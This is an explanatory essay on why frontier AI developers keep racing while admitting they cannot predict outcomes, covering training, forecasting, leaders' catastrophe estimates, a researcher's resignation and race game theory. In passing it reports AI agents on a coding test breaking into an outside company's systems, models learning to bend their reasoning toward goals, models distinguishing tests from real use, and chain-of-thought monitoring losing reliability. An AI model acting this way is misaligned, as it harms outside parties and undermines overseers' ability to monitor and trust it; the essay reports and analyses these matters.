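# Why AI developers race ahead while admitting they cannot predict the outcome

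## Who is building frontier AI, and why can they not predict how it will turn out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and code, reason, and operate other software, whereas older AI programs mostly did one thing, such as playing chess. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and is led by Demis Hassabis. They compete with Elon Musk's xAI and Meta in the United States, and with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that their work could end in catastrophe and that they cannot foresee how it will turn out, yet they keep building stronger models.

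Few companies can afford to build frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Nearly two thirds of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China.

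### From data to deployment

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and a big model has billions or trillions of weights. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. During pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then run for weeks or months, repeating one exercise. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the piece that actually came next had been given probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, which researchers call the loss, and the exercise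 starts again.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers give it examples of the behaviour they want, and they use reinforcement learning, rewarding some of its answers and penalising others. They also train it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, a much simpler process that is also less interpretable.

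Developers test the model between rounds of post-training. They run it on exam-style benchmarks, have testers try to get harmful answers out of it, and check for abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, that would require extra protection under the company's safety framework. This framework is a published policy that sets out which safeguards the company requires at each level of capability. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic published results on cybersecurity skills, a broad assessment of alignment (explained below) and an assessment of the model's welfare.

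The company then connects the model to filters, a chat window, web access and other tools, and deploys it. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either by customers or inside the company. Internal deployment matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have systems that are more capable than any the public can use. After release, developers watch how the system performs and adjust it.

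### Grown more than designed

None of these steps requires anyone to know in advance what the finished model will be like. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) called AI "grown more than designed". To a first approximation, a computer produces it by repeating a simple optimisation step a vast number of times. An engineer who designs a bridge knows what each beam is for, but nobody chose what each weight in a neural network does. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained network, much as neuroscientists find them in brains, but they still cannot describe how the whole network works in terms they can fully understand.

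So studying these systems is largely an experimental science. Pachocki writes that researchers at OpenAI do make testable predictions, but that the large training runs are experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results". The results also become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable, partly because current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, which leaves developers with a lopsided picture of what they have made.

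The deeper problem is generalization, or how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations unlike the training. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of it, and Pachocki thinks one is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. This gap matters most for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, including in unfamiliar situations. In the essay's terms, a system has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the task it is given, and value alignment if it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when somebody is trying to trick it. A system can pursue its task diligently and still have poor values, and its diligence then makes things worse.

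Developers have two main ways of training for alignment, and Pachocki reports a weakness in each. They can have another AI grade the model's actions against a written specification and reward good conduct, which works well on average but is unreliable in situations the grading did not cover. They can also steer the model towards the well-behaved part of what it learned in pretraining, but enough further training on very hard objectives can teach it to twist its decent-seeming thoughts to allow whatever achieves the goal. Lacking a theory, OpenAI relies on observing the model by reading its chain of thought, which the company tries to leave ungraded so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. OpenAI's own evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable.

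Tests before release do not fill the gap either. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes their behavior in a test less reliable evidence of how they will behave in real use.

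Not everyone accepts the word "grown". Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Frightened by Silicon Valley's Talk of Braking AI", 2026) objects that people choose the data, the objective and the optimiser, and hold the off switch. It argues that talk of growth shifts responsibility, and that a thing can be inexplicable without being uncontrollable. The point about responsibility is sound, because a company is still responsible for a model it trains and sells, even if the model is "grown". But developers can control what goes into a training run without knowing what will come out, and that ignorance makes forecasting hard.

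### Capability, behaviour and society

"Unpredictable" refers to at least three different things here, and a developer could be fairly good at forecasting one but hopeless at forecasting the others.

One thing developers cannot predict is what the next model will be able to do. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its skill in them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. According to the institute, performance in this area was already improving rapidly, so further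 progress was expected, but a training plan with no security tasks gave little hint of how large it would be.

Even pretraining loss, the quantity that developers measure most carefully, can depart from its trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. The trend rests on only 13 models, and the analysts fitted the break after seeing the data, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the decline. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same figures as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued, a question that outsiders had previously had little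 data to settle. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had judged a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between then and 2030. That judgment was reasonable, and it shows how little anyone could rule out. Even a correct forecast of the loss would not establish which particular skills a model would gain.

Developers also cannot be sure that a model will behave as they intend. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, and the trend grew with later models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI audited its training data and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward favoured answers that mentioned the creatures over answers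 to the same problem that did not.

Nobody had intended this, and the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it was rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality as in samples with it. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model produces more such answers, and some of these become training examples that make the model even more likely to produce them. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company released it in its coding tool with an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

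The episode partly supports both sides of the argument over "grown". People chose the reward and could remove it, which is consistent with Huxiu's commentary, but the company took months, and several models, to discover what it had rewarded. Not every unintended habit is as easy to spot or as harmless as a goblin. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

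Developers are even less able to test how society will respond. Economists disagree about what AI will do to jobs. Some expect new work to replace what disappears, while others expect widespread automation to push down employment and wages. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered is consistent with either view. It shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Even a company that knew every ability of its next model couldn't say which economists are right, because the effect on jobs depends on what employers, workers and governments decide to do with the model. Governments also typically take years to pass major legislation, while the best systems improve from month to month.

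### Known odds and unknown odds

Developing frontier AI is less predictable than rolling a die, because a die has known odds. Suppose a gambler wins £10 on any roll except a six and loses £30 on a six. The average gain per roll is 5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 30, or about £3.33, so a gambler who can afford the losses should play. Economists use the word "risk" for cases like this, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. Since Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, many of them have reserved "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody knows the odds.

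If the same gambler plays with a die that nobody has examined, the gambler has to guess the chance of the bad face. The formula still accepts any number, but whether the game makes money depends on the true chance. On average, the gambler gains if that chance is one in six, breaks even if it is one in four, and loses £3.33 a roll if it is one in three.

The odds of most outcomes from frontier AI are unknown. There is no long record of comparable cases from which to count failures, there is no complete list of possible outcomes, and the odds for one model may not hold for the next. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind about specific harmful behaviours, and that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power, typically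 set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Some smaller matters do have known odds, such as how often goblins come up in a week of ChatGPT traffic.

A Bayesian would reply that a person can always attach a number to a belief and act on it, as some AI leaders do when they quote percentages for catastrophe. This is true, and it may be the best anyone can do. But such a number measures a person's confidence, and two informed people can give figures that differ tenfold without either having made a mistake that the present evidence would expose. If the decision to go ahead depends on which of them is right, it can't be settled by calculation.

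### When the models do the research

The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the same, makes forecasting even harder. Pachocki has "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into it. OpenAI already uses its models on a large scale. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that on the day the essay appeared, the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures the volume of work, but not how much faster the research goes.

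A toy calculation illustrates why this matters for prediction. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build and each later generation takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, so that nothing speeds up, ten generations take ten years. If *r* is 0.9, they take about six and a half years, and if it is 0.5, they take two. If research gets harder faster than the models get better, and *r* is 1.1, they take sixteen. Pachocki does not claim to know *r*, yet modest differences in it could determine whether governments are able to follow the change.

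OpenAI also hopes to use an automated researcher to work on alignment. Huxiu calls this circular, because a system that nobody understands would be working on the problem of how to understand such systems. Pachocki wants people to stay involved and build the case for safety step by step, but this answers the objection only if they can still follow what the automated researcher is doing.

### The puzzle

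Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it billed as the world's most intelligent model, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. An earlier *Behind the Curtain* column quoted Amodei's warning that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But he also steers OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, because he sees it as the only way to stay at the frontier.

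These people have a large say in what their companies build, and they have chosen to continue. Possible explanations are that competition pushes them to, that they believe a rival would do worse, that they expect to manage by correcting errors as they appear, that they trust their own ability to avoid the danger, and that they think the benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

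## How much danger do lab leaders admit to, and do they mean it?

All those explanations assume the people running the companies believe their own warnings. If the warnings are only a sales pitch, there is little to explain, because a company that expects no catastrophe has no reason to hold back. So we need to know what the leaders have said, what they stood to gain by saying it, and what they have given up because of it.

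### The warnings on record

In February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI, Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a system was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than out of malice, because most goals could make use of resources that people now use. He compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will toward bacteria. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their objective in ways nobody predicted. A few months after the post, he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "in the meantime there will be great companies".

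In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, in Fortune). That May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, counted more than 300 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks. The statement committed nobody to anything, which probably made it easier for competitors to sign together. In March, more than 1,000 people, including Musk, had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Hinton did not sign it, and said that if people in America stopped, people in China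 wouldn't.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, keeps a dated list of such remarks, and most of the older entries in the table are on it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Altman's most recent statement comes from TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* (2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

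| Speaker | Date and occasion | Words | Event meant | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011, written interview on the forum LessWrong | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Sam Altman | February 2015, own blog | "probably the greatest threat" | Human extinction | None; AI might be ten or a hundred years away |
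| Sam Altman | January 2023, StrictlyVC interview | "lights out for all of us" | Not spelled out | None |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2023, Guardian interview | "as seriously as other major global challenges" | AI risks in general; no number | None |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023, *The Logan Bartlett Show* | "between 10 per cent and 25 per cent" | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
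| Elon Musk | March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilating humanity | 5 to 10 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025, interview with Axios | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Not defined | None |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026, post on X | ">10% within the next decade" | AI killing all humans | 10 years |
| Sam Altman | November 2026, *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani* | "we can't get it back" | Permanent loss of control to AI; no number | None |
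| Paul Christiano | November 2026, Hinton Lectures | "maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | 1 year |

Lab leaders have also made reassuring remarks, which a campaign group has no reason to collect, so the record as a whole is less uniformly grim than the table. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. In July 2026 he thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

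### Why nobody can average the figures

A p(doom) is a person's subjective probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei's latest figure (25%), the middle of Musk's range (15%) and Hubinger's lower bound (10%) are estimates of different things, so their average of about 17% is not an estimate of any single risk.

Hubinger meant the death of every human being. Amodei in 2025 meant things going "really, really badly", which includes extinction but presumably also an engineered pandemic that most people survive. Suppose someone gives 25% to that broad category and thinks one in five of those outcomes would be extinction. Their probability of extinction is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. That is at most half of Hubinger's, though in a headline the person with the 25% would seem the more frightened of the two. Altman's category is also broad. In a September 2026 post, which Scribner (2026) covered in *Sam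 Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, he named two ways for AI to go very badly: humans lose control of it, or it concentrates enormous power in one person, company or country. Everyone could survive the second.

The time horizons differ too. A probability *p* over *n* years is equivalent to a constant chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*) each year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is therefore about 1% a year, and Musk's answer is between 1% and a little over 4% a year, depending on which ends of his two ranges are used. Christiano's 20% in one year would grow to 89% over a decade at the same rate. That is not his estimate, since he gave no ten-year figure and the danger is unlikely to stay constant while the systems keep changing. Amodei's figures have no stated period, so they cannot be converted.

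Some of the figures are also conditional. Legg's range was for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, so an overall forecast would also need the chance of such AI arriving. Christiano thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could, while the 20% was his overall estimate for the coming year. In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but was optimistic, because he expected humanity to unite to reduce the danger if it became plain. An estimate of that kind includes a guess about how people will react to the danger.

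Nobody has described a repeatable method for producing these numbers. The two ends of Legg's range differ tenfold. In a September 2026 interview, Altman said he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as 10%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a 10% crash risk just before take-off.

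Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. But if the risk can't be estimated, neither Altman nor anyone else can tell when OpenAI has crossed that line. According to Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *Altman深度访谈* ("In-Depth Interview with Altman", 2026), he called the chance that AI ends civilisation "non-zero" in October, which rules out only a chance of zero.

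The figures do support the weaker claim that lab leaders do not regard the danger as negligible. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, said in May 2023 that he had not met anyone in the labs who put the risk below 1%. If they think the risk is even that high, their decision to race ahead needs explaining.

### What other researchers think

Company leaders' estimates can be compared with those of researchers who have less at stake. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed machine learning researchers, and in late 2023 it received answers from 2,778 who had published in six leading venues. In one question, it asked what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

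The wording of the question affected the answers. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that the median in the 2022 survey was also 5%, but rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The second number should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so chance could explain the gap in one survey, but the same gap appeared in 2023 with many more respondents. More likely, the mention of losing control brought a particular story to mind, which made a higher number feel right.

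These surveys have other weaknesses. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. Most respondents did not work on frontier models, and they answered about three years before the events of 2026. Still, the surveys' medians are of the same order of magnitude as Hubinger's figure, so concern about extinction is not confined to people with AI company shares to sell.

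### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". Within days the post had more than 110 million views.

As Stanciuc points out, Coxon called the safety work at his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. In Coxon's account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but had locked themselves into a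 race to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Two Anthropic research leads then backed Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers only had methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

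Coxon had no misconduct to report, although an Axios headline called him a whistleblower. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would later force people to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that colleagues sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

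The episode is good evidence of what some well-placed employees believe. Hubinger is responsible for the work he said lacked a plan, and he had little to gain personally from admitting it. But three people who chose to speak up are not a representative sample of the staff, and Hubinger's "we" does not establish what Amodei believes. The episode is also not evidence that the danger is as large as they think.

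Much of the public did not take the posts at face value. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke writes that people explained them as a campaign for AI regulation, self-promotion, or a way to raise share prices. Some people thought nobody could really believe that AI might kill everyone, because anyone who did would be bombing data centres instead of posting about it. The writer Cal Newport responded to Hubinger with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

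### The case that the warnings are self-serving

The suspicion has good grounds. A technology that could end the world must be very powerful, which makes it attractive to investors. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a share sale and aimed to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly hoping for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before his employer planned to sell shares, and many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing.

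An older version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. Bove reported in 2023 that some experts thought chief executives like Altman were drawing attention away from misinformation and bias just before an election year.

Another version concerns regulation. A company that already runs expensive tests loses little if the government requires everyone to run them, and its rivals lose more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, makes this case against Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing AI. He argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei has only ever asked for regulation that gives his company an advantage. Karpf still thinks Amodei's concern is sincere, but believes it comes second to commercial ambition and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

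The most awkward evidence is about lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI said it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That may well be true, but it does not explain why a company that fears losing control of its models would resist outside audits.

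These accusations are usually made together, but they do not fit together well. If OpenAI's leaders issued warnings to get regulation, they would be unlikely to fight the audits. The lobbying fits better with the idea that audits demand much more of a company than warnings do. Altman did ask Congress for regulation in May 2023. But according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the concerns he listed ranged from privacy to economic impacts and left out the threat to humanity's existence. If he was using the fear of extinction to win favourable rules, he would have had reason to mention it to Congress, which writes them. The omission does suggest, though, that he adjusts his message to his audience.

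The Anthropic version is harder to test, because a company would ask the government to make its own practices compulsory whether it wanted an advantage or thought those practices were necessary.

Fear of extinction does not look like an industry-wide sales technique, because most other people who profit from AI have played it down instead of spreading it. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, told a reporter the same year that he had never worried about the technology. The warnings come mainly from Musk and the founders of a few specialised labs. This does not prove that the founders are sincere, since a small lab might gain from fear in ways that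 Microsoft would not, for instance by recruiting anxious and talented researchers.

Altman answered this charge in the October interview. He agreed that some people use the risk as an excuse for concentrating power, but said this did not mean the risk was unreal. His reasoning is sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point at greater length. If a chief executive gains from talking about a danger, that doesn't change how a very capable machine would behave, though it does affect how far to trust the executive.

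### Early words, private words and costs

A leader's behavior helps show whether they are sincere only if sincere and insincere leaders would tend to behave differently. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and that 90% of sincere leaders would warn the public but so would 80% of insincere ones. A warning then raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If 30% of sincere leaders would give up something valuable, compared with 5% of insincere ones, that sacrifice raises the probability from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate why a sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning.

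Warnings that predate the companies are some evidence that the leaders mean what they say, because nobody could have written them to promote a share sale in 2026. Altman's 2015 post came before OpenAI. Musk called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" in October 2014, before he had an AI company. Amodei said in 2017, four years before Anthropic, that he could see no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence couldn't destroy humanity, although he was then working at OpenAI. Legg's 2011 warning is weaker evidence, since he had helped to found DeepMind the year before. A small group of writers, including Yudkowsky, had been making the argument since the mid-2000s, before any of these warnings and with no company to promote.

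Even the early warnings may have been self-interested. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a talented executive in 2015 could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. And a leader who believed this in 2015 may have stopped believing it after ten years of running a company.

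Lab leaders' private letters should be better evidence of what they believe than their public ones. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly no one could. In June, setting out plans for what became OpenAI, he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Because these emails were private, they count against the idea that Altman invented the concern for a public audience. But Musk was rich and famously afraid of AI, and Altman wanted his money, so the emails don't show whether he would have written the same to somebody indifferent to the subject.

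Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, when the company was about to go public in an enormous listing. That was a substantial sacrifice, though the OpenAI shares he still holds soften it somewhat. But he was an employee who left, so his sacrifice isn't evidence that the leaders who stayed mean what they say.

Altman's clearest claim to have sacrificed something for safety is the delay of OpenAI's share sale. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that the sale would not take place until 2027 because of safety concerns, and that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. That promise has required no sacrifice so far. The delay might have been a sacrifice, but three days before the interview appeared, Nolan had reported that OpenAI's timetable was slipping towards 2027. If the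 sale was going to be late anyway, Altman may have cited safety to explain a delay it did not cause. He says he holds no direct stake in OpenAI and wishes he had taken one. Having no direct stake weakens the simplest financial motive, though a person can want power or a place in history without owning shares.

OpenAI has held back products too. Zhao reports that it halted the release of Astra 6.1, a model that had failed its safety standards, and the company paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer. Those decisions presumably reduced its revenue and delayed its work. But a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same after such an incident. On 28 August, while the investigation of the break-in was still under way, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.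 Anthropic went on preparing its share sale in September, although it later put off training a model.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that the leaders made up the danger, but it is a much poorer guide to how strongly they believe in it. Leaders might make sacrifices of this size if they thought catastrophe quite likely and saw no better course, but they might equally do so if they thought it a remote possibility that deserved some precautions.

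### Agreeing without feeling it

A third possibility, besides sincerity and salesmanship, is that a person accepts an argument and repeats it honestly but still doesn't expect its conclusion to come true. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect can all differ. Yudkowsky and Soares think this describes some of the leaders, whose statements about the end of the world they see as having a "missing mood", a phrase they take from the economist Bryan Caplan. Their main example is Altman's line about great companies in the meantime, which expresses no grief or horror at the prospect and no urge to do anything about it.

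In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% and cheerfully pointed out that this left a 75 to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Musk said in June 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". In September 2026, Fortune asked Altman about the strain of his job and chose his answer "You get used to anything" for the headline of *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

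A lab leader's tone is weak evidence of whether they mean what they say about the danger. Surgeons who joke while operating can still take death seriously. A chief executive who wept in interviews would probably be accused of acting, so a critic can find insincerity in a light tone or a grave one. Yudkowsky and Soares have also spent years trying to persuade lab leaders to stop, and they present this part of their account as a guess.

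If leaders had accepted the danger only in the abstract, arguments would change their conduct very little and a vivid incident would change it a good deal. Something like this happened at OpenAI. Altman had known since at least 2015 that programs reach their goals in unexpected ways. Yet he told Shontell that the Hugging Face break-in had surprised him, and described it as the "biggest single redirection" of OpenAI's approach to safety. He said it had made him realise that "we're in a different league now". A leader who had felt the danger all along might also have changed course, because the break-in was new evidence about what the models could do, but Altman's surprise is odd given that he had warned about this sort of behaviour eleven years earlier.

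This account fits Coxon's complaint that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, but not his description of Anthropic, where he thought people understood the danger and were racing anyway. It also doesn't fit Marks's remark that the most senior employees worry the most. If Coxon and Marks are right, the danger seems real to Anthropic's leaders, and their reason for continuing to build must lie in the race itself.

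## Would a rational developer race even if everyone shared the disaster?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students who grasp the argument about extinction first ask "Why are we still building this?" The usual answer is that if one developer stops, another will build it anyway. That may be an excuse, but it may also be correct, in which case a developer could fear the disaster as much as Coxon does and still race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the reasoning is correct, but not whether anyone in a company follows it.

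### Two games that look alike

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, two captured partners in crime each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. In the AI version, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all mental work. The payoffs below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to explain a view it then argues against. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

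| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a developer who is certain that its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for racing.

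Now suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a hurried system is dangerous even to the company that wins with it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Racing, like hunting hares, yields 2 whatever the other developer does. Holding back yields 3 if the other holds back too and 0 if the other races, so it is the better choice for a developer who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Both racing is still a stable outcome, but so is both holding back, because neither developer would gain by racing alone. They would need a way to check on each other, but no penalty for racing.

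So it matters which table describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents states with a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which states would race because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage and they put their own survival first. But they also argue that, on those same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the erosion of liberal democracy more likely. If they are right, a state that understood its own interests would want to hold back as long as its rival did.

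### How much safety a team gives up

Besides racing or holding back, real developers can skip a few precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

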